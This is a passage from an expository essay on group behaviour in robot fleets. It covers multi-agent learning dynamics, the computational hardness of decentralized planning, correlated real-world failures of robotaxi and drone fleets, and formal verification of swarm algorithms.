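| Opposed interests (Γ below 0) | One stable outcome | Chaos or repeating cycles |

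With more players, learning is less likely to reach a single stable outcome. When rewards are unrelated, the boundary in a game with p players lies at

α/β = √((p − 1)e),

where e is about 2.718 and β is rescaled for the size of the game. The ratio has to exceed 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 11.5 for fifty. Players can always forget faster, but then they learn less from experience and choose more nearly at random. Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos is the norm in complicated games with many players. They could simulate only small games, such as five players with four moves each, so the conclusion about large groups depends on a calculation for games with infinitely many moves.

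A fleet with a shared purpose can become chaotic, although the table suggests that it should expect only several stable outcomes, as in the corridor. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies a very large population of agents that repeatedly choose between two resources, such as two lifts, each of which gets slower as more agents use it. The agents' interests are strongly aligned, since everyone gains if they spread out well. The paper proves that the population settles if all the agents learn slowly enough, but becomes chaotic if they all learn fast enough and one resource is slower than the other.

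The cause is overshooting. If the robots are all alike, and x is the share of them using the slow lift, the share in the next round is

x / (x + (1 − x) e<sup>a(x − b)</sup>),

where a is the learning rate and b is the share at which the two waits are equal. Take b = 0.3. If a is below about 9.5, the share settles at 30%. With a = 20 and a start at 35%, it goes to 17%, 75%, almost zero, 14%, 81% and almost zero again. Over the last three of these rounds, the slow lift's average share is 31%, close to the equilibrium value, but the average wait is about 59% longer than at equilibrium.

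Bielawski and colleagues proved that the long-run average always converges to the equilibrium value, even when the rounds are chaotic. A designer could therefore predict how much work each lift will do in a year and order spare parts. But the designer can't use the average to decide whether the space outside the lift is large enough, because that depends on the worst round.

### Computing the best plan

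A designer could avoid learning altogether and compute the best set of policies. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows how hard this can be, with a result usually dated to 2002. In its setting, several robots share a reward and have a fixed number of steps, but each sees only its own sensor readings. The problem is to decide whether any set of policies earns at least a given reward on average.

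For two or more robots, Bernstein and colleagues proved that this question is NEXP-complete. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution, which may itself be exponentially long, in exponential time. "Complete" means that the question is as hard as any in the class. No method can answer every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, n. The worst cases probably need doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup>. The question is far easier for a single robot that sees everything, where ordinary methods solve it efficiently. For a single robot with a partial view, it takes at most exponential time.

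The number of possible policies gives some idea of the difficulty. Suppose two robots each have a one-bit sensor and choose between two actions ten times, taking a reading before each choice. A policy has to specify an action for each of the 2,046 sequences of readings a robot could have when it chooses. That allows 2<sup>2,046</sup> policies for one robot and more than 10<sup>1,231</sup> pairs of policies for the two.

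A lone robot can condense its past readings into one set of probabilities about its surroundings, so it does not have to search through its policies like this. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a group of robots generally cannot summarise its readings this way. Each robot has to allow for what the others may have seen and what they will do as a result.

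Bernstein and colleagues proved their result with a puzzle about tiling a huge square, in which only certain tiles may lie side by side. Two agents each see one randomly chosen position and name a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire square. Eighty random bits are enough to choose both positions from a square about a million tiles wide, so a game of about 80 steps can require a plan for about a trillion tiles.

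Safe fleets may still be possible to design, because this result concerns the best plan in the worst case, and a hospital only needs a safe plan that is good enough. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem drops to NP-complete, a much lower level of difficulty, if the robots' movements and readings do not affect one another and together reveal the full situation. Robots may come close to meeting these conditions if they work on separate floors, but not if they share a corridor.

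### Random games and real fleets

Sanders and colleagues drew their rewards at random and let every player affect every other, but a robot in a building mostly affects the robots near it. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) studied agents that play only against their neighbours in a network. Their learning rule has an exploration rate, T, which corresponds to α/β. They proved that learning settles on a single outcome if T is greater than δ × ρ, where δ (delta) measures how far neighbours' interests coincide and ρ (rho) is roughly the number of neighbours per agent. Group size affects this threshold mainly through ρ.

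In simulations of a network version of the rock-paper-scissors game, each pair of agents had a fixed chance of being neighbours. When that chance was 5%, giving each agent about seven or eight neighbours, learning settled at values of T below 2 with more than 150 agents. When it was 75%, learning could fail to settle with as few as 25 agents, each with about 18 neighbours. Earlier work, in which every agent affected every other, had reported failures with only five agents.

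Leonte and colleagues suggest that designers of robot swarms could limit how many neighbours each robot has by reducing the robots' communication range. This would not help at a crowded doorway, where robots affect each other by standing in the way. Their agents also play the same game repeatedly, while a robot's situation changes as it moves.

Real learning is also noisy. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) showed that persistent noise generally prevents learning from converging. But they proved that in strongly monotone games, where the players' incentives pull them back towards one equilibrium, the players always return to its neighbourhood and spend most of their time there. They also estimated how long a return takes. The guarantee of return can fail in other games, but where it holds, a designer can plan for occasional departures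 from the equilibrium without knowing when they will happen.

### Freezing the policies

Most of these difficulties arise during learning, and an operator can stop learning before the fleet is deployed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that if the other agents no longer learn, a robot's surroundings behave consistently again and methods for single learners suffice. In the first formula, π<sub>−i</sub> stops changing. If the whole fleet stops learning, engineers can find out which side of the corridor it has learned to use and simulate it for as long as they like without its policies changing.

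The operator still has to choose when to stop training. Many guarantees cover only the average policy over the whole of training, but a robot normally runs the last one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player's average policy can play each move about a third of the time while its latest policy plays almost all rock. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) describes modified learning rules whose last policy converges, but notes that they require someone to dictate every agent's learning method. An operator can set the method for its own fleet but not for another company's.

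Such convergence can also be slow. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the players observe only their own rewards. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T<sup>1/4</sup>, where T is now the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Testing the exact policies that will run on the robots is usually more practical than relying on the theory of how those policies were learned.

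Freezing the robots' policies does not make the group's movements easy to predict. The gathering robots of Gauci and colleagues had fixed policies, but finding out where a cluster would form still required a simulation. People in the building can also change their behaviour. If visitors discover that robots always stop for them, they may start walking straight through a queue of robots, and conditions will no longer match those in the tests.

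Robots with memories can also change their behaviour even if their networks stay the same. The language models in the naming game switched conventions without further training because each agent's record of recent encounters had changed. To keep a fleet's conventions fixed, an operator has to limit or reset such memories too. But a fleet that cannot adapt at all will block a fleet with the opposite convention every time they meet.

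A short test of robots that keep learning can be badly misleading. In the most chaotic games Galla and Farmer studied, the probability of a move could fall as low as 10<sup>−72</sup> for long periods and then rise until the player used it often. A tester who watched during a quiet period would conclude that the players had abandoned the move. Under this learning rule, a move's probability never reaches exactly zero, so the only way to rule the move out for good is to remove it from the list of options. A built-in speed limit does this for speeds above the limit.

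Frozen policies rarely stay in use for the whole life of a fleet. Operators retrain them to fix faults or add tasks, and a retrained fleet may settle on a different equilibrium, in which case the old test results no longer apply. If the operator installs the new policy on every robot overnight, any fault in it will be in the whole fleet by morning.

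## How deployed fleets have failed together

Driverless taxi companies install the same policy on every car, and their cars have already failed in groups several times. In some cases the cars got in each other's way or competed for the same help. In others, many cars failed because they shared software, a network or a trigger, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A useful test is whether a single robot in the same place at the same time would also have failed. If so, the failure had a common cause, and adding robots only multiplied it. Otherwise, the failure came from interaction between the robots.

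### Cars honking at each other

On 28 July 2024, people living beside a Waymo car park in San Francisco began to hear the company's empty taxis honking at one another, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. The cars parked and recharged there between rides. Neighbours told one resident that the honking peaked at about four in the morning.

Waymo had recently taught its cars to honk when another car reversed too close to them. The company told reporters that this worked well in the city but that it "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots" (CBS News, *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*). A car reversing on a street usually has a human driver who needs the warning, but in the car park it was another Waymo backing into a space.

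One resident said the noise started with a couple of honks and got worse as more cars arrived, Digital Trends reported. The honking may have increased faster than the number of cars. If every car parked next to a reversing car's space honks at it, tripling the number of cars using the car park triples both the number that reverse and the average number of neighbours each has. That makes nine times as many honks, as long as the car park isn't full.

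Waymo's cars still honked at each other after the company released its first patch. A livestream of the car park, set up by a resident, Sophia Tung, recorded them honking at 4 a.m. on a Saturday, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. A Waymo director then joined the livestream to apologise and explain a further update. Pena (2024) reported in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* that the company would like its cars to be able to recognise other Waymos.

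The honking was an interaction effect, since a lone Waymo would have had no other car to honk at. But it was hardly weak emergence in Bedau's sense, because one can derive it without a simulation, from the rule and the fact that cars reverse into spaces there all night. The company had apparently considered how the rule would work among human drivers, but not among copies of its own car.

Interactions between cars can also block a road. California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that in December 2025, two empty Waymos touched at low speed while turning in a congested dead-end street. Both stopped and blocked a third, and staff had to drive the two cars away. Stopping after a collision is sensible for a single car, but the stopped car becomes an obstacle for the next one.

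### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant, a person who can see through its cameras, to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

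The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and for some hours Waymo noticed no unusual difficulty at dark junctions. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their normal level. Waymo did not explain the five-hour delay, though the sun set at about that time. Answers came more slowly, and some cars waited for them at junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

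Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, nearly two per car in the area. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, seems to have counted each stop as a separate car when it reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo said the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers, so not all of them happened at dark signals.

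The worst hours for the city came after Waymo had suspended the service. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., and a quarter of the incidents involved more than one car. Stopped Waymos blocked public transport vehicles seven times, once for 41 minutes. The city believes it missed some incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

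One ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and came upon a stopped Waymo. Staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, waiting for the people who could have cleared the road.

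If only one Waymo had been caught in the blackout, it would almost certainly have received a quick answer and driven on. The power cut triggered the problem for all the cars, but the worst delays arose because so many of them were waiting for answers from the same people. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025).

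### How the requests piled up

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars makes 200 requests for help an hour, or one per car every five hours on average. If the operators can answer 600 requests an hour, they are idle two-thirds of the time. As long as the requests are independent, the hourly total has a standard deviation of only about 14, so the fleet could run for years without coming anywhere near 600.

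Now suppose that each car sends two requests an hour during a blackout. That makes 2,000 requests an hour across the fleet. The assistants still answer 600, so the backlog grows by 1,400 an hour.

The queue grows at that rate only at first, because a waiting car makes no new requests. After an hour, about 600 cars are waiting. The queue levels off at 700, when the other 300 cars make two requests an hour each, matching the 600 an hour that can be handled. Each waiting car then stands still for an average of 70 minutes.

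The queue also outlasts the blackout. If requests for help return to 0.2 per car per hour, the assistants need about 90 minutes to clear 700 waiting cars. A similar lag may be one reason reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

The example also shows how a method can work in small outages and fail in a large one. The table assumes that only some of the 1,000 cars are affected by the outage and that the others request help at the normal rate.

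| Share of cars in the blackout | Requests per hour | Initial growth of the backlog per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | none |
| 10% | 380 | none |
| 20% | 560 | none |
| 30% | 740 | 140 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 1,400 |

The backlog starts to grow when about 22% of the cars are affected. An operator whose fleet had handled outages of 10% and 20% without much delay would have good reason to trust the method, even though a slightly larger outage would make it fail.

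This threshold stays the same if the operator hires assistants in proportion to fleet size. A fleet of 100 cars, with assistants who can answer 60 requests an hour, would also be overloaded once 22% of its cars were in the blackout, but it would leave at most 70 cars stopped in the streets instead of 700. A small trial can therefore reveal the overload, if the testers think to simulate a blackout, but it gives little idea of how the overload would affect a city.

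The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, was struck by pictures of Waymos blocking other Waymos. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, which is hard if the company's software and remote assistants treat each car as independent. Smith also suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are poor, so that delays grow beyond what a shortage of assistants would cause. In a simple queue, for example, a request from the car at the front of a jam might wait behind requests from twenty cars that could not move even if someone answered them. Smith was speculating before Waymo had explained the events, but the company's account of a backlog fits the speculation. By the March hearing, Waymo had created a system for ranking problems by priority.

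Waymo has made two other changes that directly affect the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which informs the cars there and reduces the number of requests they send. In the example, a fleet entirely within a blackout would avoid a backlog if each car sent no more than 0.6 requests an hour. But many cars share the mark, so if an operator marked the wrong district, every car there might become too confident at once.

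### The stall in Wuhan

Shared systems can make even rare faults dangerous. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any evening, independently. On average one car stalls per evening, and the chance that 100 or more stall on the same evening is less than 1 in 10<sup>158</sup>. If instead the cars never stall on their own but all depend on a server that fails on one evening in 1,000, each car is as likely to stall as before. Its individual record looks the same, but about once every three years all 1,000 cars stop together.

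Something like this seems to have happened in Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go. Police began to receive reports of its cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). Some stalled on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

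The police blamed a "system failure", which could mean many things. Industry analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested a problem with the cars' connection to Baidu's servers or a weakness in their software. Either could have triggered a "safe stop", a fallback that halts a car when it can't continue safely. The analysts thought its designers may not have considered what would happen to traffic if many cars stopped this way at once.

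If they are right, each car did what its designers intended. Each would probably have stopped even without the others nearby, which makes this a common-cause failure. The number of stopped cars still affected the harm, because traffic can get round one stopped taxi far more easily than a hundred.

Such correlated failures have an analogue in conventional transport, although The Next Web (2026) said they had none: a signalling fault can stop every train on a line. But railways have long planned for such faults, and stopped trains do not usually block ambulances.

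China responded by pausing new permits for driverless vehicles. Three government agencies met officials from cities with driverless taxis and called for local reviews, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. During the pause, companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to other cities (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). The pause also applied to Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stalled. Some cities have since resumed issuing permits, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

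### Repeating the same mistake

Cars with the same software can fail at the same moment or one after another, as each meets the same situation. In February 2024, Waymo recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same truck within minutes of each other (Fortune, 2025).

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a motorway construction zone. Five more did something similar on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's submission to the US road safety regulator, attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other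 hazards, or both.

The April measures may not have been enough because information about planned closures mainly helps a car that misses a sign. It helps less if the car sees the cones but treats them as a lesser problem than something else on the road. Waymo stopped driverless motorway trips again in May, and in June it recalled all 3,871 driving systems capable of making them. It estimated that every one had the defect, as expected with identical software.

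When cars run copies of the same policy, one car's mistake is a fairly good predictor of what the others will do, which is much less true of human drivers. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that Waymo should have investigated, and considered stopping, after the first event on 11 April instead of waiting for more. He counts the construction zones as the third case, after flooded roads and stopped school buses, in which Waymo kept its cars running after a quick fix that turned out to be inadequate.

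Shared software also lets a company fix a whole fleet faster than it could retrain as many human drivers. Waymo began installing the new version on 16 June, and by 29 June all of the nearly 4,000 affected cars had it.

### Drones that landed together

The drones in a light show follow planned paths, which rules out weak emergence, but a common cause can still make many of them fail together. On 25 May 2026, during a performance of a show with about 1,000 drones, 83 fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour and six came down on a boardwalk, according to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026). Nobody was reported hurt.

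In Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*, the operator, Skymagic, said that an unexpected change in radio conditions after take-off left some drones unable to determine their position with certainty. It said these drones then carried out failsafe landings. This is the operator's explanation rather than an official finding, as Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, scheduled its report for the last quarter of 2026. DroneXL (2026) interprets the statement similarly, saying that the drones lost their position and used the only safe response available to them.

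Each of these drones was responding to its own loss of position, so it would probably have landed even if it had been flying alone. Landing is sensible for one drone over water, but a show's plan has to allow for 89 landings. Skymagic added that no drone had left the safety boundary. If that is right, the boardwalk lay inside the boundary, which therefore protected people only if the organisers had kept them off the boardwalk.

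An earlier accident, in Melbourne in July 2023, has an official explanation from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). An operator launched 500 drones in wind above their limit. The pilot did not know that the ground computer displayed the wind speed, and the software gave no active alert (ATSB, *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting*). The pilot saw that drones were out of position, but the swarm automatically began to move to the show area anyway (ATSB, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*). Drones then collided with one another, and 427 were lost (Australian Aviation, *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River*).

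The drones' planned paths would have kept them apart, but once the wind had pushed them off those paths, they could hit each other. A guarantee that robots will not interfere with each other may therefore depend on conditions that a common cause can remove for all of them at once.

### Safe cars in an unsafe fleet

The individual cars may still drive well. By the time of the blackout they had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, and Waymo says they have improved road safety. If they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, that would be strong evidence that they are safer in ordinary driving.

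It would reveal almost nothing about the blackout, however. A stopped car that blocks an ambulance has not crashed, and if the patient's condition worsens during the delay, no crash statistic will include it. Even a rise in crashes on one evening would barely change the average. Suppose each of the 829 cars had driven 100 miles during the outage. That would be about 0.08% of 100 million miles, so a crash rate ten times the normal one would have raised the overall figure by less than 1%.

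The 82% figure would therefore be the same whether a fleet's rare stalls were scattered over the year or all came on the same evening. The difference matters to a city because ambulances and fire engines can get round a few blocked streets but not hundreds. If the cars really are that much safer, the city also has to weigh the jams against the injuries the cars avoid on every other day of the year, and a regulator who banned the fleet to prevent jams might well cause more harm.

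### What was foreseeable

The stalls during the blackout were foreseeable in some detail. City officials had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars blocking traffic before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that covered what to do if remote assistants were overwhelmed. The hotline had also failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

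These known weaknesses became a city-wide problem only because the fleet was large. An engineer who knew how often cars ask for help during a blackout, and how many requests the assistants can answer, could have calculated the limit beforehand with the arithmetic above. Waymo nevertheless presented the blackout as a novel challenge, and it had never handled that many requests. Koopman has said that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut the cars' communications as well as the power, in which case adding assistants would not help.

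Nobody outside Baidu could have predicted the particular fault in Wuhan, and its cause may still be uncertain. But designers know that servers and connections fail, and they gave the cars a fallback for an event of that kind. Even without knowing what would trigger the fallback, they could have asked what would happen if every car used it at once.

A single car could make the construction-zone errors. Testing one at a closed ramp or a row of cones might have revealed them, if engineers had chosen the right ramp and cones. The honking required only two cars and a parking space. A large fleet mainly makes rare situations common. If one car meets a situation once in ten years, 3,871 cars meet it about 387 times a year, or more than once a day.

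Smith proposes a safeguard that would apply whatever the reason a driverless car can't complete its trip. Engineers call the state the car should reach in that case a "minimal risk condition", and he has argued for four years that the standard defining the term should set a minimum for what counts. Under a strict minimum, stopping in a live traffic lane would not qualify. A designer could write that rule before knowing anything about blackouts or server failures, and each car could follow it without information about the others. A limit on the number of stopped cars in a district would be harder to keep, because cars that have lost their connection can't count one another. Even the simpler rule depends on the rest of the fleet, though, because a hundred cars trying to pull over at once may not all find a space.

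## Proving group behaviour before deployment

Waymo's cars had coped with small blackouts, but that was weak evidence that they would cope with a large one. A proof covers every case that a mathematical model of the fleet allows, not only the cases that someone has tested. The difficulty is finding a model close enough to the real robots and still simple enough to reason about.

### From one robot's rules to a claim about the swarm

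Several teams have tested their methods on the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together by radio. Each robot can detect how many other robots are within range, but not where they are. It normally drives straight ahead. If it has fewer than α (alpha) neighbours, it turns round, because it may be leaving the swarm. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction, so the swarm doesn't collapse. A larger α produces a smaller, more tightly connected swarm.

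In *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005) translated a simplified version into logic. They put the robots on a grid, allowed only four headings, set α to 1 and left out collision avoidance. Each robot is then in either "forward" or "coherence" mode and either has a neighbour or doesn't. Its policy becomes a state machine, a complete list of the conditions it can be in and what it does in each.

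| Mode | Has a neighbour? | What the robot does | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Yes | Moves forward | Forward |
| Forward | No | Turns round and moves | Coherence |
| Coherence | No | Moves forward | Coherence |
| Coherence | Yes | Turns left or right and moves | Forward |

Winfield and colleagues stated what the group should do in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p is true now and at every later step, and ◇p means that p is true now or at some later step. "□ no two robots touch" is a safety property, and "◇ every robot has cleared the junction" is a liveness property. The combination □◇p means that whenever p is false, it later becomes true.

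Winfield and colleagues then joined the rules of all the robots into one long formula, Swarm, which also requires the robots to move one at a time, in any order. The claim to prove is

Swarm ⇒ □◇(every robot has a neighbour).

If all the robots follow their rules, they may still lose contact, but there will always be a later moment when every robot has a neighbour. This claim doesn't specify any robot's path, so a designer can state an emergent behaviour exactly without knowing how the robots will produce it.

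Winfield and colleagues reported that an automated prover could slowly handle a rewritten version of the problem with a fixed number of robots and a finite grid, but they did not present a finished proof.

A prover works on the formula as written, so someone has to check separately that the formula means what the designer intended. For example, a property that requires every robot to have a neighbour would still hold if four robots split into two pairs that drifted apart for ever. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in a stronger property they wrote, which requires at least k neighbours but lets the swarm break into groups of k + 1. Their formula for robots moving one at a time has a smaller flaw. It is a chain of "exclusive or" signs, so on the usual reading it is also true when three robots move at once.

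### Two robots pass and three fail

A model checker is a program that examines every state a finite model can reach and, if a property fails, prints a run that breaks it. *Towards Temporal Verification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and Fisher, 2011) used one to analyse a swarm algorithm. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) extended the work and reported detailed results for the alpha algorithm.

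Dixon and colleagues studied robots that moved on small square grids whose opposite edges connect. Each robot could detect others in the eight surrounding squares. The robots started out connected and avoided collisions. Under four different assumptions about timing, the researchers asked whether each robot would have a neighbour infinitely often, meaning that no robot would permanently be left without one.

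| Who moves when | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, as long as every robot keeps getting turns | Fails | Fails |
| Once each per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Once each per round, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| All at the same moment | Holds | Fails |

In one failing run, two robots drive north, one behind the other, while a third, in the next column, drives south. After one step the third robot has lost contact. It turns round and follows the others, but all three move at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind. On a grid five squares wide, the robots are back in the same positions after five steps. A model checker can show that the third robot may never catch up, because its model is finite and a run that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same steps for ever. Timing a run could not show this, however long it lasted, because the robot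 might still catch up later.

Dixon and colleagues consider simultaneous movement the most realistic assumption. Real robots drive at nearly the same speed and check their radios several times per step, so two robots that lose contact react almost together. The assumption is plausible, but Dixon and colleagues adopted it only after the other assumptions had produced failures that do not match how real robots behave. The proof for two robots therefore depends on a judgement about hardware that might not hold for a robot with a failing motor.

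The failure with three robots is much better established. Dixon and colleagues reproduced it in a separate simulation, and it persisted when they doubled the radio range or raised α to 2. It also reflects a known flaw in the algorithm: if a robot is joined to the rest of the swarm by a single link and that link breaks, the others do not react because they still have enough neighbours. Dixon and colleagues proved that, when all the robots move together, such a failing run on one grid can be extended to any larger grid, but success on a small grid does not guarantee success on a larger one.

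### Where computing power runs out

On a grid of n by n squares, a robot has n² positions, four headings and two modes, so r robots have (8n²)<sup>r</sup> joint states. On the five-by-five grid, two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have eight million. On an eight-by-eight grid, three robots have about 134 million. When the robots moved simultaneously, Dixon and colleagues' desktop computer finished the two-robot cases in under a second, but took more than an hour for three robots on a six-by-six grid.

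Typical experiments with the alpha algorithm use 40 robots, which would have more than 10<sup>108</sup> joint states on the eight-by-eight grid. If the work grows in proportion to the number of states, a computer a million times faster than those of 2012 could handle only two more robots.

Engineers can shrink the model by removing repetition. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) described positions in the alpha algorithm relative to a reference, so that the checker does not have to treat the same formation in two parts of the grid as two cases. If the reference is one of the robots, this divides the number of states on the eight-by-eight grid by 64, or by 256 if all headings are also relative to that robot's. Each added robot multiplies the number of states by 512, so even the larger reduction does not fully offset adding a fourth robot.

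Another approach is to ignore where the robots are and count how many are in each mode, much as the foraging equations do. This makes it possible to check larger groups, but a model without positions can't show whether a doorway stays clear.

### One proof for every group size

A proof about a fleet of 30 robots does not cover a fleet of 31, so the operator has to redo it after adding a robot. In parameterised verification, the goal is a single proof that covers a group of any size. Xu (2005), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Systems*, calls this one of the most challenging problems in verification. Apt and Kozen (1986) showed in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can take any set of rules and any property and always determine correctly whether the property holds for every group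 size, even if each member has only finitely many states.

No program can decide, for every robot design, whether a given behaviour will stay absent in groups of every size. Suppose each robot stores one symbol and can read and change its neighbours' symbols. A row of n robots can then act as the memory of a computer with n cells and carry out any computation that fits. If a robot switches on a red lamp when the computation finishes, the lamp stays off in rows of every length exactly when the computation never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for all computations, whether they finish.

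Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every fleet, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular fleet. No operator needs a guarantee for infinitely many fleet sizes. If a hospital will never own more than 200 robots and each has finitely many states, a computer could in principle check every fleet size from one to 200. The problem is then decidable, and the obstacle is the number of states to check.

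Researchers can also restrict the kind of swarm. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) look for a cut-off, a group size at which checking a property gives the same result as checking it for any larger group.

One verification method follows a few robots individually and treats all the others as a crowd. It records which states at least one robot in the crowd occupies, but not how many robots are in each. This simplified model includes everything a group of any size can do, so a property that holds in the model holds for every group size. The model may also include behaviour that no real group can produce, so a failure in it doesn't prove that a real group would fail. When a property fails in the model, the program looks for a group size, called the cut-off, that is large enough to reproduce everything the crowd model does,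 even when more robots join. Some swarms have no cut-off, and for those the search may never end.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio found a cut-off of three robots for the alpha algorithm on a five-by-five grid. A swarm of three fails to stay connected, so any larger swarm does too. Finding the cut-off took about nine minutes. Checking one group size at a time took 15 seconds for three robots and 197 seconds for five, and ran out of time at seven. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give α as 2 but report that two robots do stay connected. This is possible only if each robot counts itself as a neighbour, since a pair gives each robot only one other.

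In this failure, all the robots start on the same square, then one goes west and the rest go east. The lone robot turns round but never catches up. If 40 robots choose at random among four directions, the chance that one will head the opposite way from all the others is less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. The proof shows only that the failure is possible. But Dixon and colleagues note that larger swarms sometimes fall apart in simulation too, so less extreme starts must also cause swarms to break up.

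In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also from 2015, Kouvaros and Lomuscio showed how to guarantee that the search ends for one class of swarm. The robots must be identical, have finitely many states, communicate only over a limited range, and move in an arena of fixed size. For any property in the logic they use, the method always finds a group size beyond which the answer stays the same. One check at that size therefore settles the answer for all larger groups, which makes the problem decidable in principle for this class. A fixed arena has no room for ever longer rows of robots, so a row cannot act as an ever larger computer memory and make the problem undecidable. The result does not cover fleets that spread over more floor as they grow.

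Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this method to the beta algorithm, an improved version of alpha in which a robot turns back if too few of its neighbours can still detect a robot it has just lost. On a five-by-five grid, they calculated a threshold of 16 robots and concluded that no swarm of 16 or more is certain to settle into one lasting cluster. It isn't clear how much this reveals about the algorithm, because they set the required number of neighbours to zero. As they word the rule, a robot turns back only if the count is below that number, and since a count can't be below zero, no robot would ever turn back. They had not yet built the method into a tool, and checking 16 robots could take a great deal of computation.

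These methods omit some of the most important safety problems. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say their first method cannot deal with collision avoidance, and its model lets robots occupy the same square. A proof that covers every group size may therefore not show that two robots will avoid colliding when they meet in a corridor.

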